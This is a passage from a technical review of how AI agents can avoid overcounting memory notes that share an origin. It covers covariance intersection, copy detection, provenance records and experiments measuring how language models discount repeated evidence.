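The stated variance *v* is never smaller than the true error variance, whatever the correlation. To see why, notice that the formula gives the same result as treating the errors as independent after raising *v*₁ to *v*₁/*ω* and *v*₂ to *v*₂/(1−*ω*). The combined estimate is a weighted average of the two, with weights *a* and *b*. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the errors and *c* is their covariance, the stated variance exceeds the true one by

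*a*²*s*₁²(1−*ω*)/*ω* + *b*²*s*₂²*ω*/(1−*ω*) − 2*abc*.

The covariance can't exceed *s*₁*s*₂. At that value the expression equals (*as*₁*k* − *bs*₂/*k*)², with *k* = √((1−*ω*)/*ω*), so it can't be negative, and any smaller covariance makes it larger. The proof assumes that *v*₁ and *v*₂ are not too small to begin with, so the rule can't correct an overconfident note.

The guarantee holds for every *ω*, so the software can choose the one that gives the smallest *v*. For a single quantity, this choice puts all the weight on the more precise estimate. With variances of 1 and 4, the rule keeps the first estimate and ignores the second. If the two estimates were known to be independent, they could be combined into one with a variance of 0.8.

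When both variances equal *v*, the rule reports a variance of *v* for any *ω*. If the two estimates are independent, the correct variance is *v*/2, so the rule reports twice the correct value. With ten such estimates, it reports ten times the correct value. At *ω* = ½ the combined estimate is the plain average, which is also the best estimate when the errors are independent, so the agent is underconfident but its estimate is no worse.

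The rule does better when the estimates are precise about different things. If one sensor measures distance well and another measures direction well, the combined estimate of position can be more certain than either sensor's estimate. Notes that all answer the same yes-or-no question don't allow this gain in certainty.

When the correlation between two estimates is completely unknown, no method of combining them can guarantee a smaller bound on the uncertainty than covariance intersection. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) instead finds the best estimate for a worst-case correlation, and reports less uncertainty. Forsling and colleagues point out that methods of this kind can't guarantee a safe bound in general, because there may be more than one worst case.

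### The version for probabilities

For yes-or-no claims, the agent raises each note's likelihood to the power of a weight, multiplies the results and applies the prior once. The weights must add up to 1. Together, the notes shift the prior log-odds by the weighted average of their separate shifts, instead of by the sum. For normally distributed estimates, this method is the same as covariance intersection, as *Fusion of finite set distributions* (2018) explains.

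Suppose three notes agree and each has reliability 0.65, which shifts the log-odds by 0.619. The weighted product averages these shifts, so from even prior odds the posterior is 0.650, whatever the weights and however many notes agree. Counting each origin once gives the same answer if the notes share one origin. If they come from three separate origins, the correct posterior is 0.865, but the weighted product still gives 0.650.

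The choice of weights matters when the notes differ. If a note with reliability 0.9 and one with 0.65 agree, equal weights give 0.803, which is lower than the first note gives alone. When notes disagree, equal weights also let repeated copies raise the probability. Three newsletter notes against one phone call give 0.577, and thirty copies against the call would give 0.641. An agent can avoid this by giving each side half of the weight, which leaves the probability at 0.5 in both cases.

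Thierry Denœux's cautious rule, which Shao and colleagues place alongside covariance intersection, prevents a weaker note that agrees from lowering confidence and copies from raising it. It uses belief functions, which can leave part of the probability uncommitted. A note might put 0.3 on the claim and leave 0.7 uncommitted, which gives the claim a probability of 0.65 if the uncommitted part is split evenly. For independent notes, the standard rule multiplies the uncommitted parts, so three such notes leave 0.343 uncommitted and put 0.657 on the claim. The cautious rule keeps only the smallest uncommitted part, which is still 0.7.

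The guarantee is weaker for probabilities than for variances. Suppose the model learned something false in training that makes all its notes wrong on 10 per cent of questions, and on the rest each note is independently right with probability 0.722. Each note's overall reliability is then 0.65. Three agreeing notes justify a confidence of 0.74, but ten justify only about 0.26, because ten notes rarely agree unless the model is repeating its false belief. The weighted product and the cautious rule would give 0.65 in both cases, which is too high for ten notes. Forsling and colleagues say that fusion outside the linear case still lacks a proper definition of a conservative result, so it can't offer the same guarantees.

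### Rules between independence and the worst case

*State Estimation* (2026) criticises covariance intersection for treating all data as totally correlated, which leaves no way to use any independent information they contain. A variant, split covariance intersection, divides each estimate's error variance into a part *e* that is known to be independent and a part *d* whose correlation is unknown, and inflates only *d*. Combining two estimates of equal variance then gives a variance of *e*/2 + *d*. If *d* is 30 per cent of the original variance *v*, the result is 0.65*v*, between 0.5*v* for independent estimates and *v* for totally correlated ones.

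If two estimates each have variance *v* and their correlation is 0.3, the correlation discount gives their average a variance of 0.65*v*. An agent that knows only that the correlation is at most 0.3 can use this figure without understating the variance, because a lower correlation would make the variance smaller. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) describes the general idea as a bound that must hold for every covariance in an admissible set. Ruling out some of those covariances can permit a tighter bound.

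An agent can split the error this way only if it knows which part is independent. The model in Bara's experiment tended to repeat its own misreadings, so although misreadings look like a natural choice for *e*, treating them as independent would have led the agent to overcount.

Taylor and Bishop, in *Homogeneous functionals and Bayesian data fusion with unknown correlation*, developed a wider family of averaging rules. These rules are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the inputs by a constant multiplies the output by the same constant. If three notes all assign probability *p* to an answer, the output must be *p* times a fixed number. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 removes that number, so copies can't raise confidence. *Formal Definitions of Conservative Probability Distribution Functions (PDFs)* (2019) proves that a large group of these rules meets its definition of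 weakly conservative.

The rules in this family give different results only when the notes' probabilities differ. For two agreeing notes with reliabilities 0.9 and 0.65 and equal weights, a plain average of the probabilities gives 0.775, and the weighted product gives 0.803. The harmonic mean proposed in *On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies* (2024) gives 0.829. Three agreeing notes at 0.65 give 0.650 under every rule, so the family doesn't help an agent whose notes are unanimous and equally reliable.

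Ajgl and Straka, in *Linear Fusion under Random Correlation of Estimation Errors*, warn that the loss from worst-case rules may be unacceptably high, and treat the correlation as random instead of unknown. An agent can do something similar with its notes. Suppose it thinks three notes are equally likely to be copies of one report or to be independent. Copies always agree, while independent notes with reliability 0.65 are unanimous only about 32 per cent of the time, so their agreement raises the probability of copying to 0.76. Averaging over both possibilities gives a probability of 0.702 that the notes are right. If the agent has a reasonable estimate of how often its notes are copies, this average is a better answer than the worst-case 0.650. Assuming the worst makes most sense when the agent has no such estimate, or when someone might be planting copies to influence it.

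### When the price is worth paying

Suppose cancelling an order saves $1,000 if the valve is being discontinued and costs $4,000 if it isn't, because the agent can't get the order back. Cancelling saves money on average only if the agent's confidence that the valve is being discontinued is above 0.8. With three agreeing notes, an agent that counts every note has a confidence of 0.865 and cancels, while one that assumes the worst has a confidence of 0.650 and waits.

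If the notes are independent, waiting gives up an average gain of about $325, but if they are copies, cancelling loses an average of $750. Waiting is therefore better whenever the probability of copying, given that the notes agree, is above about 30 per cent. If cancelling were easy to reverse and a mistake cost only $1,000, the agent would need to be 50 per cent sure, and it would cancel whether it assumed the notes were independent or copied. If it had to be 95 per cent sure, it would wait under either assumption. Assuming the worst changes the decision only when the required confidence is between 65 and 86.5 per cent.

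An agent that assumes the worst about all its evidence can never be more than 65 per cent sure from notes with reliability 0.65, even if it phones the supplier, checks an invoice and visits the factory. It should therefore assume the worst only about notes whose correlation it doesn't know. If the three unexplained notes count as one, a phone call from a source known to be separate raises confidence to 0.775. A separate invoice then raises it to 0.865, which is enough for the agent to cancel.

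Too little confidence can do as much harm as too much when waiting can't be undone. Suppose the supplier accepts final orders only until Friday, and the agent will order the valve only if it is 80 per cent sure that production is ending. Even if three independent notes support that conclusion, the worst-case rule keeps the agent's confidence below 80 per cent, and it misses the last chance to buy.

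## Can an agent tell which notes share an origin?

Every correction except assuming the worst case depends on knowing which notes come from the same document. An agent can try to infer this from the text of the notes it retrieves, or it can record each note's source when it writes the note.

### Two correct answers for the same text

For the two agreeing reports in Bara's theorem, the correct posterior is 0.700 if one copies the other and about 0.845 if they are independent. The text can be identical in both cases, so a rule based only on the text must give the same answer in both. Because the correct answers are 0.145 apart, the rule must be wrong by at least 0.072 in one case.

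Answering 0.772, halfway between the two, keeps the worst error to that minimum. Picking an answer at random doesn't help, because the average errors in the two cases still add up to at least 0.145. The unavoidable error also grows with the number of notes. At a reliability of 0.65, it is 0.107 for three agreeing notes and 0.174 for ten.

Despite the theorem, an agent can treat similar text as evidence of copying if copies usually resemble each other more than independent notes do. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely similarity follows shared origin in practice.

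### Grouping notes by wording

One proposed defence is to group notes with similar wording and count each group once. For each of 200 invented companies, Bara collected four revenue reports, either all from one memo or each from its own memo. Each report gave a revenue estimate and a short explanation. Bara left the estimates unchanged but replaced the explanations with stock text, worded either alike or differently across the four reports. Software then turned the explanations into embeddings and grouped explanations whose embeddings were close enough.

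The number of groups should have depended on the number of memos, but it depended mostly on wording. Changing from similar to different wording raised the average number of groups by 1.425, while going from one memo to four raised it by 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero. When four reports on a single memo were worded differently, the software treated them as several sources, and the share of its ranges that contained the true revenue fell by 12.5 percentage points.

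A better threshold would not have fixed the method. The software merged 62 per cent of the pairs that had similar wording but came from different memos, and it separated 85 per cent of the pairs that had different wording but came from the same memo. Bara tried every threshold that could change the grouping, and the worse of the two error rates never fell below 84.6 per cent.

The stock text contained nothing about any particular memo, so it gave the software no clue to which memos shared an origin, and the near-zero effect was almost inevitable. Bara had first asked the model to write in different styles, but this changed how accurately it read the memos, which would have confounded the comparison. The experiment is a stress test of how badly wording can mislead such a rule. Real notes contain names, figures and quotations, which may reveal more about their origin.

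### Finding copies in the news

Metales and colleagues looked for near-copies among 200,000 news articles. They broke the opening of each article into overlapping five-word sequences and linked two articles if at least about 60 per cent of all the sequences in the pair appeared in both. By this measure, 18.9 per cent of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet.

Of 150 linked pairs of articles that were labelled, 52 carried the same news-agency story and 40 came from newspapers with the same owner. Another 31 were syndicated columns, press releases or republished articles. The remaining 27 were linked by mistake because they shared boilerplate such as login pages and paywall notices. Deleting lines that recur across many articles raised the share of correct links from 82 to 97 per cent.

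The detector found 92 per cent of reprints that had lost their credit line, first line and last third. It found none of the 600 rewrites that three language models produced, because a rewrite keeps the facts but hardly any of the original's five-word sequences. Rewrites matter more for an agent, since a write-back copy is a language model's rewrite of an earlier note.

Metales and colleagues therefore tried a test based on names and other details. Software lists the people, places, organisations, dates, amounts and quotations in the later article and calculates what share of them are missing from the earlier article. If that share is below 40 per cent, the software treats the later article as a copy. A reporter who covers an event independently usually adds a new witness or figure, while a rewriter usually doesn't.

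| Later article | Share the test treats as a copy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 | 91% |
| Rewrite by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Rewrite by Llama 3.2 | 81% |
| Rewrite by phi4, told to add invented details | 74% |
| Published article from the same source as the earlier one | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 1% |

The test misses most published articles that share a source because journalists who work from a wire story or press release add names and figures. Five-word overlap does better on these articles because some keep long passages from the source. It ranked an article from the same source above an independent report about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent when comparing names. No single test handled both kinds of copy well.

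A missed copy matters because the agent counts it as a new source. If a detector catches each of ten copies with probability 0.92, independently, it misses at least one 57 per cent of the time. In practice the misses cluster. Metales and colleagues had phi4 rewrite each of 20 articles ten times, and the test based on names missed 6 per cent of the rewrites. It missed at least one rewrite in 15 per cent of the sets of ten, compared with the 46 per cent expected if misses were independent.

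An agent can't apply the test to its notes unchanged, because notes are much shorter than articles. Two independent notes that a supplier will stop making a certain valve this year would contain the same supplier, valve and year. The later note would add no new name, so the test would merge them. The test also can't distinguish a note that confirms a claim from one that denies it if both mention the same things.

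### What shared mistakes reveal

Database researchers worked on a similar problem before language models could rewrite text. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) looked for websites that copied from one another by comparing their mistakes. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so independent sources often agree on the truth but seldom make the same mistake. Sources that share an unusual mistake are therefore probably not independent.

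In their model, an independent value is false with probability *ε*, and a false value is equally likely to be any of *n* possibilities. A copier copies each value with probability *c*. Comparing two sources value by value changes the odds that one copies the other:

- A shared true value multiplies the odds by (1 − *ε* + *cε*)/(1 − *ε*).
- A shared false value multiplies them by (*cn* + *ε* − *cε*)/*ε*.
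- A disagreement multiplies them by 1 − *c*.

Dong and colleagues set *ε* to 0.2, *c* to 0.8 and *n* to 100 for their test on real data. A shared truth then multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2 and a shared falsehood by about 400, so about 33 shared truths raise the odds as much as one shared falsehood.

Detecting copying requires knowing which values are false, which in turn requires knowing who copied. The software therefore estimates who copied whom, takes a vote that discounts likely copies, and uses the winning values to estimate the copying again. In one example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sources copy a third, and a plain vote gets three researchers wrong. The software first put the probability of copying between two independent sources at 0.87, because they shared three answers. Once the vote had identified those answers as true, the probability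 dropped to 0.18, while it stayed at 0.97 or above within the group that did copy. The second vote got four of the five researchers right, and giving more weight to more accurate sources corrected the fifth.

Even uncertain copying can affect the vote. Suppose three sources give the same answer, each pair has a 0.4 probability of copying, and copiers copy 80 per cent of their values. The first source counts as 1 vote, the second as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.68, and the third as 0.68², or 0.46. The total is 2.14 votes, close to the 2.08 that the full calculation gives. An agent that is unsure which of its notes share an origin could weigh them in the same way.

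Dong and colleagues tested the method on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 computer-science books. They checked the results for 100 of the books against the covers. A plain vote gave the right authors for 71, and discounting likely copies raised this to 83. The full method, which also accounted for each shop's accuracy and the similarity between lists, got 89 right.

The approach suits an agent's sources better than its notes, because two notes often have only one claim in common, whereas bookshops list many of the same books. An agent could compare several years of predictions from two trade newsletters, then use the result to decide how much to discount their next agreement. Exact dates and part numbers would help most, because there are many ways to get them wrong. A yes-or-no claim has only one wrong answer (*n* = 1), so a shared mistake multiplies the odds of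 copying by only 4.2.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that using shared mistakes to detect copying fails when sources copy from a good source, because they then have few mistakes to share. Sources can also make the same mistake without copying, as when several newsletters each rely on an outdated product list. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) add in *Data Fusion* that two sources with little in common may still be related, because one may have copied only a small part of the other.

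Shared mistakes are even harder to interpret when one model writes all the notes, because the model may misread a source the same way twice. The agent would be right to discount two notes that share an error, but it couldn't conclude that one was copied from the other.

### Recording ancestry as the agent writes

An agent can avoid much of this guesswork for its own notes, since its software can record where each note came from when the agent writes it. In *Forget the Lineage* (2026), anything the agent receives, such as a message or a document, is a source and has no parents. Anything the agent writes has links to its parents, the texts it came from. In the paper's example, Alice tells the agent her new door code on Monday. That evening the agent writes a summary of the day and a separate note that Alice has a new code, and on Tuesday it uses the summary to write a weekly profile. The links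 lead from all three notes back to Alice's message.

*Forget the Lineage* uses the links to find everything an agent must erase when it deletes a source. An agent weighing evidence could follow the same links backward to collect each note's sources, as the method of Huang and colleagues requires.

It is hard to decide which links to store. In the example, the software records all of Monday's messages as parents of both the summary and the note about the door code. It can track which texts were in the context window, but not which ones the model used. If two messages that day independently confirmed a delivery date, and the agent wrote a note on each, both notes would have the same list of parents. An agent that merges notes with a shared origin would then count the two confirmations as one.

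The alternative is to have the model cite its sources, but models leave many out. In the audit by Liu and Zhao, the citations were not enough to support 42.5 per cent of the notes in one collection and 51.0 per cent in the other. When Liu and Zhao added passages that a keyword search found in the earlier history, about 60 per cent of those notes were supported. So the model had omitted necessary evidence for between 25 and 31 per cent of all notes. An agent that trusts the citations will treat two notes as independent if they rest on the same uncited message, and will undercount a note's evidence if the note combines two sources but cites only one.

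Some software creates links automatically from matching strings. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) describes a system that links a tool's output to a later tool call if a web address, file name or similar identifier from the output reappears in the call. The paper calls this reuse of text, since a match doesn't prove that the output caused the call. The method would also miss the connection if an agent read the newsletter and put its conclusion in its own words.

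Even a correct link may show only that a source influenced a note, without showing that it supports the note's claim. Wang and colleagues separate influence from support because a tool's output can affect a decision without justifying it. For example, an article about steel prices might remind the purchasing agent to check its valves, and the agent might then find the newsletter. A full log would link the article to the resulting note, although the article is no evidence about the valve. To count origins, the agent needs to know which links show support.

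A complete trail back to the source doesn't show that a note is accurate either. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) proves that every state its memory system stores leads back to an original observation, as long as the archive keeps that observation, but this holds even if the system extracted the facts incorrectly. *MAP-Graph* (2026) lowers a note's trust score for every summary, message and rewrite between the note and its source. Two notes written directly from the same newsletter would both keep a high score, so the agent would still need to check whether they share a source.

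Some forecasting agents record shared origins in words. The notebook in *AlphaBet* (2026) contains a list of evidence that the agent can add to but shouldn't delete from. Each entry holds a fact, the outcomes it favours or counts against, its date and a comment on its source. Because the agent's reasoning disappears after each session, its instructions are to write down judgments such as "three articles, but all cite the same press release". *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise keeps only a notebook between forecast dates, discarding the earlier conversation and search results.

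The best time to make such a comment is while the article is still in the context window, because the agent can see the agency credit or the words "according to a statement", which a one-line summary would lose. If the model misses the press release, though, it will record three sources instead of one.

### Origins that no record contains

An agent's records begin when it opens a document, so they can't show that two newsletters drew on one press release. The agent therefore has to combine its records with some form of copy detection for outside documents. *Forecast-Dojo* removes near-identical articles from its news collection for this reason, but evidence from Metales and colleagues indicates that a filter for similar text would miss rewritten articles.

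Bara points out that reports can depend on each other even when no document links them. Two surveys may sample the same population, and two sensors may pick up the same environmental noise. A provenance record can prove that two notes share a source, but not that they don't. Where several agents share a store, a record may also be false. If independent evidence gets more weight, an agent gains influence by hiding where its notes came from. Wang and colleagues found that few systems report any protection against altered records.

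The model's training is another kind of hidden origin, and it may affect every note the agent writes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) provides evidence of this by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The figure was 97 per cent for two related Llama models and 99.87 per cent for a Google model and one from the company Writer, although the researchers knew of no public link between the latter two. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. A developer who has a second model reread the newsletter may therefore get something close to the first model's opinion again.

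*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. For each pair of models, the correlation between their errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as causes. The correlations overstate the shared influence because they come partly from the outcomes themselves. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had learned nothing in common.

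A developer can check for the influence of training by asking the model for an answer before it reads any documents. In Bara's version, the model's guesses from company names alone correlated with the true revenues at 0.165, below the preset limit of 0.20. The result could be quite different for real companies. If the model already believes that the supplier is leaving the valve business, the agent has reason to distrust the model's readings of vague documents. The check can't tell a false belief from real knowledge, and it would miss a belief that surfaces only when the model reads a particular phrase.

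### A test that would settle the question

None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets that Wang and colleagues catalogued covers the complete chain of provenance. A decisive test would need documents whose ancestry the researchers know, including rewritten press releases, and an agent that reads them over many sessions and writes back its own notes. The researchers could then check the agent's judgments about which notes share an origin against the known ancestry, and report false merges and false separations separately.

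*RECON* (2026) comes close to providing the documents. Its software first builds a graph of events, evidence and conclusions, with links that mark which items depend on or corroborate others. Language models only put the graph into words, and the correct answers come from the graph.

The earlier example of three notes that were equally likely to be copies or independent gives a rough standard for how accurate an agent's records of origin must be. Without records, the agent's best answer was 0.702. If it trusts its records completely, it answers 0.650 when they show copies and 0.865 when they show independent notes. This gives a better Brier score than 0.702 only if the records are wrong for fewer than about 18 per cent of such sets. If the agent knows how often its records are wrong, it can combine them with its prior, and they will then never make its answer worse on average.

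The test based on names meets this standard for phi4's rewrites of whole articles, where it misses 9 per cent and wrongly merges 1 per cent of independent reports. It fails for published articles from a common source, missing 83 per cent. Measuring the same error rates on an agent's own short notes, with parent links and with citations by the model, would show which records are worth keeping. It would also help with the problem Bara leaves open, which is how little information about ancestry an agent needs to come close to the correct posterior.

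## Do language models discount shared origins when told of them?

Suppose the purchasing agent's records correctly show that three of its notes come from one newsletter. The records make its confidence more accurate only if the language model gives those notes less weight when it judges the claim. People often fail to make this adjustment even when they notice that reports overlap.

### People who notice the overlap

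Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid people to estimate a number, such as how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers each drew an imprecise signal of the true number. One group saw all four signals, while the other saw the first signal and three reports, each averaging the first signal with one of the other three. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could recover each hidden signal by doubling a report and subtracting the first signal.

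In one round the signals were 1,989, 781, 440 and 2,285, which average about 1,374. The second group saw 1,989, 1,385, 1,214.5 and 2,137, which average about 1,681. A plain average of the second group's numbers gives the first signal five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each estimate from 0 for the correct answer to 1 for the plain average of the numbers on the screen. The median score was 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 without them. Tripling the payment only lowered the median with overlapping reports to 0.65, and people didn't improve over ten rounds. About 17 per cent of those who saw overlapping reports were close to the correct answer, while the rest averaged 0.79. In a simpler version with fewer signals, the median dropped to 0.00. Most people could therefore do the arithmetic but didn't see that they needed it, and drawing their attention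 to the overlap helped a lot.

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, ran a similar test with news articles instead of numbers. They had 240 people read invented articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. Some read four positive articles, each citing a different expert, and one negative article. Others read the same five articles, except that all four positive ones cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

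Four articles with four experts raised agreement by 15 points compared with one article on each side. Four articles with one expert raised it by 13 points, or 0.61 standard deviations. The 2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Readers might reasonably have assumed that the four journalists had each checked the expert, so the second experiment used essays by students, who could not have checked anything, and gave every positive essay the same six facts. The increases were 12 and 11 points. In the third experiment, people had to identify the sources before giving a rating, and the increases were 14 and 11 points. The difference was in the same direction in all three experiments, so people may discount a shared source slightly. They did discount it properly when the claim was about something a witness could see directly.

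### Reprints in front of a news judge

In the experiment by Metales and colleagues on claims about invented people, the four models could rely only on the reports in the prompt. Without any report, they accepted at most 1 per cent of 80 false claims. The reports came from invented outlets. Some prompts included a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. Others replaced the note with a table of each report's outlet and wire-story number. The models accepted these shares of the false claims:

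| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 3 copies and note | 3 copies and table | 3 different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| phi4 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Two extra copies raised phi4's acceptance from 0.21 to 0.90. When phi4 could also answer "unsure", it accepted 33 per cent of the claims after one report and 96 per cent after three copies. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, since they had no way to tell the two apart.

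A judge that used the note correctly would accept a claim backed by three labelled reprints about as often as one backed by a single report. None of the four judges did this. The note made little difference to Llama 3.2 and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest with three copies, but with ten labelled copies it accepted only 20 per cent of the claims, compared with 93 per cent for a single report.

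Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note most consistently, but it overcorrected. It accepted none of the claims, true or false, so with the note it gave the reports less weight than a single unlabelled report. A purchasing agent that reacted this way would ignore the newsletter entirely once told that three of its notes came from there.

The agent's own copies would usually differ in wording, which makes the label harder to use. When the note described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 1.00 to 0.36, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's stayed at 0.97 and phi4's at 0.99.

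### Recognising a shared study without using it

A model can ignore a shared origin even when it can identify it. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, using medical papers, some of which report on the same clinical trial. In one case, the claim is that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The model starts with the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then receives either a later analysis of STRIVE or a report of a separate trial, ARISE.

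The researchers asked the model two kinds of question about each case, in separate calls so that it never saw its earlier answers. In one, it had to identify which of two later papers came from an independent trial. In the other, the researchers added one later paper to the evidence and asked how well all of it supported the claim, including whether the new paper was independent corroboration.

In each of the three original cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 picked out the independent trial in 10 of 10 calls, but it also wrongly marked the second of two papers from one trial as independent corroboration in 5 of 5 calls. Across nine cases, it recognised all 45 exact repeats and empty updates as adding nothing. The error occurred only with new text from an old study, which is also what an agent sees when it retrieves a rewritten note.

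The sample is small because the 15 mistakes come from only three medical questions, and repeated calls on one input mostly show whether the answer is stable. Two cases the researchers added later gave similar results, with 4 mistakes in 5 calls each.

For these later cases, Krishna and colleagues also tried a prompt that gave every paper's trial identifier and told the models to combine evidence by trial. GPT-5.5's mistakes fell from 4 in 5 to none in both cases, and it still gave the independent trial credit in every call. With the same prompt, two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, were wrong in 5 of 5 calls. In one of the original cases, the researchers told the models directly that the new paper came from the same study. GPT-5.5 stopped making the mistake, but Qwen3-4B did not.

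In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) found the same gap between recognising a fact and using it across 13 models. Their 500 invented scenarios include conflicting reports about things like a schedule or an item's location. They asked each model direct questions about the reports, including which original record each came from, and asked in separate calls which version of events the evidence supported. They then changed one feature, such as whether several reports traced back to one record or to separate ones, and measured how many of the model's choices changed.

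GPT-5.4 and the open model Qwen3.8-27B both answered all the questions about the reports' origins correctly. In the main set of scenarios, changing the records from shared to separate shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Qwen3.8-27B's by 0.4. A difference in how well the models knew the origins therefore can't explain this gap.

The effect also depended on what else was in the scenario. GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by only 0.7 points in the same test, probably because the sources' past accuracy also varied and the model followed accuracy almost completely. Its choices shifted by 42 points in a different set-up that compared two messages from one record with two from separate records. These figures don't show which model was right, because the scenarios had no correct answer until a trusted record settled the matter. They also measure only choices, so a model may have become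 less confident without changing its choice.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the prompts for three Qwen models without adding evidence. The clearest results came from swapping the past accuracy of two disagreeing sources. Qwen3.5-27B could nearly always identify the better source, but the swap changed only 1 per cent of its choices. That figure rose to about 26 per cent when the prompt restated the relevant facts. Arranging the facts as a ledger made no further difference, but adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64 per cent. For shared origins, the ledger increased the effect by about 10 points in the two larger models, and the rule increased it from 36 to 58 points in the smallest. A purchasing agent should therefore put the shared origin next to the question, with instructions for handling it, instead of leaving it in a log.

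### Obeying a rule and gaining from it

Shao and colleagues could measure whether a model discounts by the right amount, which yes-or-no answers can't show, because each of their cases has an exact posterior. They registered their main tests in October 2026, before collecting any data. The 2,976 cases had the same structure as in their comparison of simpler rules, with three notes from each of two sources. The prompt gave the prior, the notes' reliability of 0.65, their dependence and which notes shared a source. Each model answered with and without an instruction to count only the earliest note from each source.

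Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the exact posterior to within 0.001 in all but two cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted at every level of dependence. When the notes were fully dependent, it gave three agreeing notes the weight of about 2.9 independent ones, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.86 instead of the correct 0.65. GPT-6 Luna undercounted, and more than half of its answers repeated the prior.

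The instruction to count once changed each model's expected Brier score as follows, with a plus sign for an improvement:

| Dependence (δ) | Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.044 | −0.030 | +0.014 |
| 0.3 | −0.023 | −0.007 | No clear change |
| 0.6 | −0.012 | +0.010 | No clear change |
| 1 | 0 | +0.030 | No clear change |

A model's gain from a rule is its error without the rule minus its error with it. Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol had almost no error without the rule, so they had little to gain. Because they followed it in every case, their answers had the rule's own error, which is largest when the notes are independent.

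Haiku gave the rule's answer in about 98 per cent of cases, both when the notes were independent and when they were most dependent. The instruction made its answers worse with independent notes and better with the most dependent ones, because its error without the instruction more than doubled as dependence increased, while the rule's error fell to zero. With independent notes, Luna matched the rule in only 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was the same as the prior. Luna hardly followed the instruction, but its answers still moved away from the prior and towards the evidence.

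A developer who checked only whether the models followed the rule would therefore have ranked Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol highest and Luna lowest. Ranking the models by how much each gained when the notes were independent would have reversed that order.

Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler instruction, telling the models that copies add nothing, that separate notes from one source may add something, and that they should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. This never worsened any of the four models' scores by more than 0.0002. But it improved Haiku's score on fully dependent notes by only 0.003, a tenth of the improvement from the strict instruction. Listing the notes under headings for their sources had almost no effect. The grouping that helped GPT-5.5 in the medical test came with an instruction to combine evidence by trial, which may account for most of the improvement.

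Two older open models overcounted fully dependent notes more than Haiku did. Qwen2.5-32B gave three agreeing notes the weight of 3.4 independent ones, and Gemma 3 27B gave them the weight of 5.5. The instruction improved their scores on fully dependent notes by 0.078 and 0.043, respectively.

When Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words, Opus no longer matched the exact posterior in most cases, but it still discounted by roughly the right amount. At a dependence of 0.3, it gave three agreeing notes the weight of 1.86 independent ones, when the correct weight was 1.70. That corresponds to a confidence of about 0.76 instead of 0.74.

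### Training a model to ignore repeats

Huang and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to respond to the origins of reports instead of how many there were. They generated yes-or-no questions with reports from sources whose past accuracy was known. In the prompt, they stated whether each report contained a new observation or passed on an earlier one.

Ordinary training gave the models the exact posterior for some of the prompts. The paper's own method added penalties that compared a model's answers to different prompts. One applied if the model changed its answer when the only addition was a repeat of earlier evidence. Another applied if a new observation shifted the answer by the wrong amount, however many repeats came before it. A third applied if the answer depended on the order of the reports.

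After eight repeats of earlier evidence, the log-odds of the Qwen model with ordinary training had drifted by 1.01 on average, enough to raise a probability from 0.50 to 0.73 without new evidence. With the added penalties, the drift was 0.09, a reduction of 91 per cent, which would raise the probability only to 0.52. In Phi-4-mini, the drift fell by 89 per cent.

A model could discount repeated reports by ignoring everything that arrives late. To check for this, the researchers compared two reports with the same author and the same displayed result, one marked as a repeat and the other as a new measurement. After ordinary training, the models responded almost identically to both, with a difference only 3 to 7 per cent as large as it should have been. The new method raised this to 77 to 78 per cent. It also reduced both models' errors in updating on new evidence by 41 to 44 per cent.

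The comparison favors the new method, though, because none of the prompts in ordinary training contained a repeat. The models trained that way saw only examples in which every extra report brought new evidence, which may have taught them to count every report. A fairer comparison would train them on the same prompts with repeats, each paired with its correct answer. The results also come from one artificial task with complete and correct records of ancestry. When the priors and track records lay outside the range of the training data, the new method made the models' probabilities slightly less accurate.

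### Prompting, training or an outside calculation

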